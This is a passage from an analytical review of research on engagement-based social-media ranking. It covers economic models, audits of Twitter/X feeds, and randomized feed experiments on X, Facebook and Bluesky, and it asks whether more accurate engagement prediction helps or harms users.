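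Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform chooses whatever content gives the longest sessions, so they do not vary the accuracy of its predictions. A crude way to vary it is to compare this fully informed platform with an uninformed one that picks p at random between 0 and 1. The uninformed platform gives users an average utility of 7.6 in the first example and 12.0 in the example where value rises with moreishness, while the informed platform gives them zero in both. But if the available content differs only in quality, the informed platform picks what is best for users and the uninformed one does worse. Whether better engagement prediction helps or hurts users therefore depends on how the available items differ.

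### Favourites that go stale

The user in that model has fixed tastes. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, describes what can happen when tastes depend on what the platform has played before. The essay summarises Knight's 2026 paper in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*.

Economists have long modelled taste as something people build up through experience. In the standard version, the more jazz a person has heard, the more they enjoy the next record. In Knight's model, enjoyment rises with familiarity up to a point and then falls, as it does with a song played too often on the radio. This makes engagement hard to interpret. High engagement may mean that a song is good or that the listener has heard just enough of that style, while low engagement may mean that the song is poor or that listeners haven't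 had time to get used to it.

Knight considers two kinds of curator, either of which could be a person or a program. The short-sighted curator understands familiarity but looks only a few weeks or months ahead, while tastes take years to form. Knight imagines such a curator in 1978, testing early hip-hop on listeners accustomed to disco and funk. Engagement would have been low, and the curator would have stopped promoting a genre that eventually became the best-selling music in America.

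The other curator treats engagement as a sign of a song's quality and overlooks how its own past choices affect what listeners are used to or tired of. Its forecasts can still become extremely accurate, because its choices keep creating the conditions that make them true. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes one form of it, which Knight calls straddling. The curator alternates between a good item, which it plays so often that listeners are sick of it, and a weak item, which it plays just often enough to confirm that it is weak. It never learns that listeners would enjoy the good item again after a rest.

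This curator correctly predicts what listeners will do if it carries on as before, but it would be wrong about how they would respond after a break from their favourites. Measuring only its next-click accuracy would not reveal this error.

Knight derived the results mathematically and then checked them with a simulation of 1,000 random trials. For both kinds of curator, the simulation measured the listener's discounted utility (total enjoyment over time, with later enjoyment counting somewhat less) and the exploration rate, which is how often the curator tried something unfamiliar. The exploration rate eventually falls to zero for the curator that mistakes familiarity for quality.

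Knight also varied the random error in the curators' predictions. As the error grows, long-run welfare first rises and then falls. Moderate errors mean that overplayed items are played less and unfamiliar ones more, whereas large errors mostly lose useful information. According to Dolan, the benefit of error is clearer with three or more items, because a perfectly accurate curator never plays a new item enough for listeners to develop a taste for it. Knight adds that large catalogues make the problem worse, since a platform can rotate through a small set of familiar items while good unfamiliar ones stay undiscovered.

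A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how welfare can rise and then fall. A song by a listener's favourite band is worth 6 to the listener when the band is fresh, 4 when the listener has heard it recently and 2 when it has gone stale. A song by anyone else is worth 1. Each play of the favourite band moves it one step towards stale, and each song by anyone else moves it one step back. A curator that always picks the most enjoyable next song will play the band every time, because even a stale favourite is worth more than the alternatives. All the curator's predictions are right, and in the long run the listener gets 2 per song.

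| Share of songs on which the curator picks wrongly | Long-run enjoyment per song |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 |
| 20% | 2.26 |
| 50% | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.89 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The accurate curator always plays the song the listener will enjoy most at that moment. It leaves out only the song's effect on enjoyment of later ones, so the loss would occur even if engagement measured momentary enjoyment perfectly.

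Knight's model varies accuracy while keeping the target the same, so it supports the accuracy claim as the first section defined it. This support assumes that overexposure reduces enjoyment, that the curator plans over too short a period or misunderstands familiarity, and that it does too little deliberate exploration. In the example, a curator that alternated the band with other songs would give the listener 3.5 per song, well above the best that random errors achieve. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, also points out that a platform could introduce variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes. Knight similarly advises platforms to judge recommendations over longer periods, keep track of what users have already heard, and explore more than seems optimal.

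The result also depends on how tired people get of a favourite. If the stale band were worth only half a point to the listener, an accurate curator would switch to other songs. Enjoyment would average 2.5 per song, and errors would only lower it. So a short-sighted curator does lasting harm when people grow tired of something but still choose it over the alternatives. This may be true of a lot of television, but Knight's paper contains no data from real subscribers. A proper test would have to follow people for years. Salvador reports that Knight proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with ones made by human editors, to see whether people tire of the algorithmic ones sooner.

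### Users whose tastes the platform never learns

A platform can also fail to discover what users like, even if their tastes are fixed and they never act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that recommends two items in each round to a user, who picks the better one or neither. Engagement is the probability that the user picks an item, and utility is how much the user gets from the choice.

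There are two types of item. Popular items have the same average value for everyone, which is 1 in the results below. Niche items are worth a lot to a few users and −1 to everyone else, with an average of zero across all users. For example, if one user in a thousand is a fan, niche items are worth 999 to that user. Each choice is also partly random, so users don't always pick the type they generally prefer.

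Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform maximizes engagement by recommending two popular items every time. They compare this with a policy that starts by offering one popular and one niche item, continues for as long as the user's choices suggest they may be a fan, and otherwise switches to popular items only. The comparison depends on the discount factor, which sets how much future rounds count. At 0 only the current round matters, and at 0.99 each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before.

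| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the platform could thus raise its users' average utility by more than half while losing about one-eighth of 1 per cent of its engagement. The loss is small because exploration ends quickly. When fans of the niche item are very rare, a user who passes over it once is almost certainly not a fan, so the trial lasts an average of 1.1 rounds for non-fans.

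Engagement barely reflects the benefit because it has a ceiling. Users already pick one of two popular items 84 per cent of the time, so a perfect match can add at most 16 percentage points. Utility has no such limit because it depends on how much the user values the item, while engagement counts a click on something mildly amusing the same as a click on something the user loves.

The 53 per cent gain is an average that almost no user experiences. With two popular items, a user gets about 1.86 per round. Exploration adds about 1 to the average because one user in a thousand gains nearly a thousand. Everyone else loses about 0.3 per cent because of the trial. If fans were one in a million, niche items in the model would be worth a million to each of them, and the average gain would be the same. If a niche podcast can't be worth 999 times as much as a popular one, the average gain would be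 smaller.

Fans must also be very rare for exploring to reduce engagement. With the numbers in the table and a discount factor of 0.99, they must make up less than about one user in 160. If fans are more common, their extra clicks outweigh the engagement lost during the trial, and a patient platform would explore even if it cared only about engagement. Besbes and colleagues also run numerical tests with a smoother spread of tastes and a platform that starts out knowing nothing about them. They again find large gains in utility for a small loss of engagement when few users like niche items and the platform is patient.

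Better prediction would help users in this model. Besbes and colleagues' benchmark for the highest possible utility is an oracle that knows from the start which type each user prefers. A platform with that knowledge would show niche items to their fans even if it optimized only for engagement, because fans pick them almost every time. The model therefore supports the claim that engagement and welfare diverge, but counts against the claim that better prediction makes users worse off. Users do badly in the model because prediction is poor, an explanation Lerman rejects.

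### Authors who write for the ranking

In these three models, the platform chooses from existing content. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), creators respond to the ranking. Each creator makes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as misleading headlines or sensational language. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort, and users like quality and dislike tricks. Users refuse any item that is worse for them than leaving, and the platform shows each user the most engaging item they would accept.

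In an example with invented numbers, two authors compete to be shown to one user, and being shown is worth 1 unit of effort to an author. A unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort, and a unit of tricks takes 0.5. Engagement is quality plus tricks, while the user's benefit is 0.2 plus quality minus tricks. Even an item made with no effort is therefore slightly better for the user than no item.

An author who puts in very little effort puts it all into tricks, up to the 0.2 at which the user would refuse the item. Beyond that, the author must add a unit of quality for every further unit of tricks to keep the user, so authors who put in more effort produce more of both. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks rise together in their general model, and they find the same positive correlation in the Twitter data that Milli and colleagues collected. If they are right, the posts with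 the most tricks will often be among the better-made ones, and a platform that removed them would lose some of its best material.

Each author has to outspend the other to be shown, and the loser doesn't get back what they spent. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing plans, each author's spending is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winning item has an average quality of 0.38, but the user gets almost no benefit from it because the tricks cancel out the quality.

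Making tricks harder doesn't help. If tricks took no effort in the example, authors would put all their effort into quality, and the winning item's average quality would be 0.67 instead of 0.38. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the average quality of what people consume can fall as tricks become harder. They suggest that a platform might raise quality by revealing more about its ranking formula, which would make tricks easier. But in the example, the user would gain nothing, since authors would add enough tricks to cancel out the extra quality.

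If the platform picked an item at random, neither author would have any reason to spend money. The user would get an item made without effort, worth 0.2, which is still more than engagement-based ranking provides. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can be worse for users than random recommendation, though they also show cases where it is better. Ranking by quality alone would give the user 0.87 in the example, but they treat this as an ideal because platforms often cannot observe quality. Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. This happens only because the ranking changes what authors choose to make, and it would be impossible with a fixed set of items.

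The platform in this model observes engagement perfectly. Suppose instead that it is less accurate, so that in the example it picks the more engaging item in only some cases and chooses at random in the rest. The user's benefit is 0.20 when every choice is random, 0.10 when a tenth of the choices follow engagement, 0.01 when half of them do, and practically zero when all of them do. The benefit falls because a more accurate model rewards provocation more reliably, as the previous section noted.

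But accuracy strengthens the incentive to produce engagement by whatever means takes the least effort. If tricks took more effort than quality, contrary to what Immorlica and colleagues assume, authors in the example would put effort only into quality, and the user's benefit would rise from 0.20 to 0.87 as the ranking became fully accurate. The example also leaves out the benefit mentioned earlier, that authors find an accurate model harder to fool, because its errors are random.

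Users in this model know how annoying an item will be before they open it, just as the user in the two-selves model knows what a visit is worth. Real clickbait works because people learn how annoying an item is only after opening it, so it can leave them worse off than if they had stayed away.

### What each model implies for accuracy

Only Knight's model supports the accuracy claim directly, and only for curators that don't look far enough ahead or that misread familiarity. Kleinberg and colleagues and Immorlica and colleagues establish the divergence claim. The examples with an ignorant platform and with random picks show that better information about engagement can hurt users in these two papers' settings, but neither paper proves this in general, and the effect reverses in both examples when quality mostly drives engagement. Besbes and colleagues also establish the divergence claim, but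 the platform in their model would serve its users better if it predicted their choices more accurately.

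## Audits that compare ranked feeds with what users say they want

The models show how engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how much they diverge in a real feed. Researchers outside the companies have tried to measure this with algorithmic audits, in which they collect the posts a platform would show a person and compare them with what that person says they want. Two audits examined Twitter, one before and one after it became X. One tested whether users wanted the individual posts, and the other tested whether the posts fitted the values users said they held.

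### Twenty posts and a questionnaire

Milli and colleagues collected their data between 11 and 27 February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked feed and covered the page while it did so. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about every post, with the two feeds shuffled together. The 806 participants could take part up to four times and produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

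Users rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each post's author seemed, and how the post made them feel. If they judged a post to be political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and on the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to be shown posts like it, choosing "yes", "no" or "indifferent".

The feeds differed most in anger. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), post authors' anger averaged 0.35 in the chronological feed and 0.55 in the ranked one, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations of users' averages in the chronological feed. In the ranked feed, 62 per cent of political posts expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed.

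Out-group animosity, meaning an author's hostility towards the opposing political side, was 0.24 SD higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. Users also felt 0.17 SD worse about the side they oppose after reading the ranked feed's posts. Of the political posts, 38 per cent in the ranked feed made users feel worse about that side, compared with 34 per cent in the chronological feed. Experiments that assign people to feeds for weeks could test whether such feelings last.

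The researchers had published their hypotheses in advance, and only one failed. They had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether their algorithms bring users back. Readers did feel slightly happier (+0.12 SD), but they also felt angrier (+0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious.

Users wanted the ranked feed's posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, and its political posts less, by 0.18 SD. Milli and colleagues' supplement gives the answers behind these averages:

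| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All posts: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All posts: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political posts: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political posts: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Political posts made up a similar share of both feeds, so users must have wanted the ranked feed's other posts somewhat more than the chronological feed's. By users' stated preferences, the ranking claim was therefore false for this feed as a whole but true for its political posts. Neither difference is large. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, and about two more wanted posts per hundred seems a small benefit for that extra time.

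### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from users' answers. They scored the twenty or so posts each user had rated, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they subtracted half a point from any post that contained out-group animosity. This deduction only affected the order of posts with equal ratings, because a hostile post the user wanted still outranked one the user was indifferent to.

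The table gives each feed's difference from the chronological one, in SD.

| | Twitter's ranked feed | Feed built from answers | Same, with hostile posts marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
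| Users want such posts | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The last row, in which Twitter's ranking achieved only about 6 per cent of the improvement available from the same posts, exaggerates the shortfall because the same answers were used both to select the posts and to grade them. If a user carelessly ticked "yes", the post entered the feed and then counted as a success. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law again, so the true available gain is smaller than 1.1 SD, though probably still much larger than 0.06 SD.

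The figures for anger don't have this problem. About half of the pool came from the ranked feed, so ten random posts from the pool would have shown about half of that feed's extra anger, or 0.24 SD. Selecting posts by users' answers reduced this to 0.11 SD. So people did choose against anger to some extent, although the selected posts were still slightly angrier than the chronological feed.

Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced partisanship and animosity almost entirely by removing posts from the other side, including their attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the side the user opposes were about as common as before, at 33 per cent of political posts compared with 34 per cent in Twitter's ranked feed. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two feeds in how users felt about either side.

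A feed that gives people what they ask for could thus show them less of what their opponents think. Whether this harms them depends on how welfare is defined, and it may be avoidable. Ranking hostile posts lower halved the share of political posts that attacked the user's opponents, to 17 per cent, without shifting the feed towards posts from the user's own side. It also satisfied users' stated preferences just as well.

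On Facebook, Agan and colleagues had found the opposite for groups defined by race or religion, where ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, whereas other kinds of favouritism are more of a reflex. If so, asking people to reflect will not remove political favouritism.

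The main limit of this exercise is its small pool of posts. A platform chooses from far more than twenty, and Twitter's algorithm had already selected about half of those twenty for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

### Nineteen values

Epstein and colleagues compared what X shows its users with what those users say matters to them in life. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and had them rank 19 basic values. The list, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, includes tradition, caring and the security of society. A browser extension collected each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

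The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed, an effect they called amplification. They left out strangers' posts so that the result would reflect how the algorithm treated accounts the user had chosen. Amplification was strongest for posts that expressed obedience to rules, the security of society or tradition, while posts that expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature were less likely to reach the feed.

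Epstein and colleagues compared each user's own ranking of the 19 values with the order of those values in the feed. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The average was +0.302 for posts from followed accounts and −0.150 for amplification. People follow accounts that roughly share their values, and the algorithm then amplifies posts that fit those values less well.

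A correlation of −0.150 is weak. When two orderings of 19 values are unrelated, a value's positions in them typically differ by 7.7 places (root mean square). The difference was 6.5 places for followed accounts and 8.3 for amplification, so the algorithm served users' values only slightly worse than if it had ignored them. A "For You" feed could even fit its user's values on balance, because it starts with posts that fit them and only shifts the mix.

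Checking whether a post fits a user's values is also a less direct test of what they want than asking them about the post. Someone who ranks caring first and tradition last may still want to see photographs of a village festival.

The average combines very different results for Democrats and Republicans. The researchers repeated the study with a plan published in advance and again found worse alignment for Democrats, while the figure for Republicans became slightly positive. They also recorded what users liked, reposted and replied to in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected.

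| Rank correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, main study | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Amplification, replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain both the misalignment and the party difference. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue, and Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded reactions, but at that weight they would contribute about two-thirds of the total score if every other reaction counted the same as a like. Democrats who argue with posts they dislike would then see more of those posts and argue with them too.

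The arithmetic makes this plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers had 961 reactions from 149 people, which means only about 65 replies across both parties. They describe the explanation as consistent with their findings and call for a larger study to test it causally.

The party difference could have other explanations. Epstein told 404 Media that X might carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats and Republicans might react differently to posts they oppose. The main statistical model also pools the posts of all users. If it yields one set of amplification scores for everyone, Democrats could get worse results just because they rank tradition and security lower, even if the algorithm treats both parties the same.

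The earlier audit, by Milli and colleagues, offers some evidence that the ranked feed does treat left- and right-leaning users differently. The ranked feed raised the right-leaning share of political posts shown to left-leaning users from 8 to 16 per cent, while the left-leaning share shown to right-leaning users was 21 per cent in both feeds. This fits the reply explanation, but it would also fit an algorithm that promoted right-leaning posts to everyone.

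### Choosing news for someone else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied how a person can engage with one thing and ask for another. They surveyed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed.

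Participants reacted about equally to posts from reliable and unreliable sources, but gave significantly more coins to the reliable ones. One participant had noticed that liking a single conspiracy post on a real platform brought many similar ones.

Kim and colleagues wanted to find out how people understand the gap, so they interviewed only people who had it and excluded four who didn't. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is. The recruitment figures imply that 34 of the 38 people who reached that stage had it, but the test was easy to meet. A person only had to react to a low-quality post and give that kind of post no more than one coin. An even split of ten coins over eight posts gives most of them one coin each, so a person with no preference could qualify. The test also compared reactions made under a one-minute limit, which encouraged impulsiveness, with coin allocations,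 which encouraged thought.

In the interviews, participants designed a news feed for an imaginary user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, by choosing and ordering posts from a set of 15. They then compared it with the same posts sorted by the reactions each post had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did.

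When engagement is negatively related to what people want, even removing random error from predictions does harm. But the researchers had stocked the set with contrasting posts, such as a conspiracy theory and a fact-check, and their engagement ranking was the same for every imaginary user. A real feed draws on a different pool of posts and predicts each person's reactions. On X itself, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the ranked timeline contained less news than the chronological one, but of higher quality.

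The participants' feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, so choosing by stated preference didn't reduce posts from the other political side as it had in Milli and colleagues' simulation. Kim and colleagues' set of posts was deliberately balanced, and 30 per cent of participants were independents. The question was also different, because Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see, while Kim and colleagues asked what somebody else's feed should contain. One participant put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. People may well recommend a more balanced feed than they would choose for themselves, and it isn't clear which answer a platform should follow.

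Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they imagined themselves as the company and wanted to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy and educational feed but picked attention-grabbing posts by mistake because they didn't know which news outlets were reliable. A platform therefore can't make good use of people's stated preferences about quality unless they can recognise which posts are good.

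### Objections to the surveys and the baseline

People who answer a survey may misremember, guess, or say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Milli and colleagues reply that platforms can keep using engagement data while giving surveys more weight than they do now. Some platforms already do this and report that more users stay, which would be surprising if survey answers were meaningless.

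The audit's design also resolves part of the objection. The researchers shuffled the two feeds together, so participants who wanted to please them couldn't easily favour one feed. Fatigue would have affected responses to both feeds, so it is more likely to have reduced a difference between them than created one. The researchers discarded about 15 per cent of completed surveys because the respondent failed an attention check.

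Shuffling doesn't correct for people wanting to appear more civil than they are. A user who enjoys a furious political post may still say "no" to more of the same, which would lower the rating of the angrier feed. To check their other results, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the posts for anger, partisanship and animosity, and each difference went in the same direction as in the users' ratings. But GPT-4's labels could not show whether a user wanted a post, so the findings on preference depend entirely on what people said. Kim and colleagues reduced the pressure to look good by asking about an imaginary user, but that meant no longer asking people what they themselves wanted.

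The chronological baseline has different problems. It favours accounts that post often. The news agency Reuters supplied 532 of the posts in Milli and colleagues' chronological feeds and only 14 in the ranked ones. The typical chronological post was an hour and a half old, while the typical ranked one was 15 hours old and had about 19 times as many likes. Accounts the reader followed wrote 69 per cent of the chronological posts and 57 per cent of the ranked ones. Any of these differences could affect how people rate a feed.

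Some of the difference may not come from predicted engagement. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, wrote 1,387 of the posts in the ranked feeds, or about 8 per cent, and 151 of those in the chronological feeds. No other account gained nearly as much. The news site Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had added code to boost his posts, which he denied. About 77 per cent of the participants leaned left, so his posts may have lowered the ratings of the ranked feed's political content. If Twitter did boost his posts, this part of the loss came from the owner's intervention and would have been the same with a better or worse prediction model.

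Milli and colleagues defend using the chronological feed as a baseline on two grounds. It accounts for whom people chose to follow, so an angrier ranked feed can't be explained by users following angrier accounts. It is also a real alternative, since Twitter users could switch to it. They concede that the algorithm influences the chronological feed over time, because people follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them and authors learn to write what it rewards. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the audit would understate the algorithm's total effect on what people see.

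*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter's algorithm made more visible, cites former Twitter scientists' point that the algorithm's effects are hard to separate from users' own choices because it learns from their preferences. Epstein and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. The algorithm may pass over posts about caring because it undervalues them, or because users who say they value caring don't much want to read about it.

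### Does a smarter algorithm drift further?

Each audit covered only one level of algorithm accuracy, so neither supports Stanford HAI's statement that a smarter algorithm drifts further from what users care about. Stanford HAI also reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures show the reverse for likes and reposts, which made up 93 per cent of recorded reactions. Only Democrats' replies went to posts that tended to conflict with their values.

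In the worked example of the selection formula, the feed with perfect predictions was worse for users than the feed from one of the two cruder models and better than the feed from the other. An auditor who saw only the final feed could not have told whether the more accurate predictions had helped or hurt users.

Comparing the two audits with each other doesn't help much either in showing whether better prediction makes the feed worse. The company probably improved its model between February 2023 and autumn 2024, but its owners' priorities, its rules and its users also changed, and the researchers measured different things. If arguing in replies brings more posts to argue with, people who reply a lot should see more of those posts over time, but that could happen without any improvement in the model.

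Milli and colleagues checked whether posts near the top of the ranked feed differed from those lower down. If selecting more strictly for engagement did harm, the first post might be worse than the tenth. They found no significant difference in any outcome, including whether users wanted the post, and if anything the higher posts expressed less negative emotion. However, the ranking algorithm had already selected all ten posts from a much larger pool, so their predicted engagement may have differed too little to matter.

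A direct test of the accuracy claim would need to compare two versions of the same algorithm. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* lists a previous version of the recommender as one possible baseline for audits, along with a chronological feed and a random one.

Without such a comparison, the audits can still support a conditional prediction. If the model's only errors are random noise, removing them strengthens whatever effect the ranking already has. More accurate predictions would then slightly increase the ranked feed's overall advantage in Milli and colleagues' data, but make its political posts even less welcome. In Epstein and colleagues' data, they would push the feed further from users' values, as Stanford HAI claims. But the prediction holds only if the baseline is a fair sample of the posts the algorithm chose from, which is doubtful for a chronological feed that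 leaves out most strangers' posts. And if the model improved mainly by learning which posts users would like or repost, the feed could move closer to their values, because likes and reposts are the reactions that agree with those values.

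## Experiments that give people a different feed

The audits asked people about single posts within minutes of showing them, and didn't change anyone's feed. In these experiments, researchers give randomly chosen users a different feed for weeks or months, then compare how much each group uses the platform and how its members feel. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a difference at the end most likely comes from the feed.

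These experiments test the ranking claim better than the accuracy claim, because most of them compare feeds that differ in much more than prediction.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

In the summer of 2023, X's users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been on the ranked feed beforehand and the rest on the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off separately. In the final survey, 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

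The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

| | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Wellbeing | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
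| Conservative views on policy and news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gauthier and colleagues measured wellbeing by asking people how satisfied they were with their lives, and the answers hardly changed. The published p-values imply a 95 per cent interval from a loss of about 0.10 SD to a gain of about 0.04 for turning the ranking on, and from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.03 for turning it off. So the ranked feed probably didn't make these users much less satisfied with their lives, but a small harm could have gone undetected. Life satisfaction also depends far more on work, health and family than on the order of posts in an app, so it is a blunt measure of a feed's effects. The paper's main outcomes don't include satisfaction with the feed itself.

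Turning the ranking on moved people's opinions towards conservative positions, for instance on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but turning it off didn't move them back. A change of opinion doesn't in itself make someone better or worse off, but this asymmetry matters for any comparison with a chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues trace it to the accounts people follow. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who moved to the ranked feed were following at least one conservative account at the end, against 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. If the users who moved had gone back after seven weeks, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. So the algorithm changes the chronological feed, as Milli and colleagues had acknowledged,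 and turning the ranking off doesn't undo the change.

The asymmetry may instead come from differences between the two groups of users. X shows the ranked feed by default, so people on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they may react differently to the same posts. The researchers reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They concede that personality traits, such as a desire for control, could still play a part.

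The political asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. If turning ranking on and turning it off really had equal and opposite effects, political results this lopsided would occur less than once in a hundred tries, by a rough calculation from the published estimates. For engagement, results as lopsided as those observed would occur about one time in five. Turning ranking on may therefore raise engagement by as much as turning it off lowers it, even though only the rise was statistically significant.

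A null result from turning the ranking off doesn't show that the ranking never had an effect. The best-known null result of this kind comes from *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months during the 2020 election campaign. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change. The paper's abstract reports effects on use, content and attitudes, but not on satisfaction or wellbeing.

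The drop in use suggests that people use a ranked feed more than an unranked one, but it doesn't show whether engagement is the right thing to rank by. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election* observes that Facebook's stock of posts only works with some kind of ranking. A chronological feed there could include posts from every group the user has joined and comments by every friend, with no penalty for people who post constantly. Even someone who dislikes engagement-based ranking would find that tiresome.

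### An engagement ranker built for the test

Bluesky, a smaller network similar to Twitter, lets outsiders write feeds for its users. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University used this to compare three feeds of its own, in an experiment that *Nature* published in 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, 2,000 active American users, all of them Democrats or Republicans, each received one of these feeds at random:

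- an engagement-based feed, modelled on those of X and Facebook
- a reverse-chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the prominence of extreme users and of people who post constantly

The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-based feed contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Kellogg Insight at the university's business school, gives a lower figure, 57 per cent, for political posts after the election. People with the engagement-based feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party.

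After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. Neither account gives the size of the difference or mentions a difference before the election. Northwestern University says only in general terms that the chronological feed was also a positive experience.

The Bluesky experiment is the most direct of these tests of the ranking claim, because the researchers wrote all the rankers themselves. The 2023 audit of X could not rule out that the owner's boost for his own posts had lowered the ratings of the ranked feed. On Bluesky, nobody could add such a boost without the researchers knowing. Judged by reported enjoyment, the ranking claim held against one alternative for part of the period. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and those weeks after the election were unusually bitter for them.

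It isn't entirely clear how the alternative feed ranked posts. The university's press release describes a ranker that also makes toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely to appear. If that is accurate, toxicity fell partly by design. But in Kellogg Insight, Brady denies making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself" and attributes the calmer feed to a fairer balance between users. If he is right, a platform could make its feed more enjoyable just by limiting its loudest accounts, without judging what anyone writes.

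The engagement-based feed had no significant effect on how much people posted, liked or shared, which is odd for a feed designed to maximize engagement. Two months and 2,000 people may be too few to detect a small rise. But Kellogg Insight also reports that hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic or morally charged posts. A small group on the fringes of the network produces most of the reactions to such posts, and algorithms that rely on the whole community's reactions then show those posts to everyone.

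If the harm arises this way, better prediction could reduce it. A ranker that relies on total reactions will show an angrily disputed post to a user who never engages with such posts. A model that accurately predicted this user's reactions would leave the post out. Most people would then see less outrage, though the few who engage with it would see more. This is a conjecture, since the researchers didn't try a more personal ranker, but it shows how the ranking claim could be true of a crude engagement ranker while the accuracy claim was false on the same platform. Experiments that replace personal recommendations with random or popular ones come closer to testing this.

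### Editing out hostility

Other researchers have left the platform's ranking in place and edited its output. They use a browser extension, as the audits do, but theirs scores each post and hides or reorders posts before the user sees them. This needs no permission from the company, but it doesn't work in the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling.

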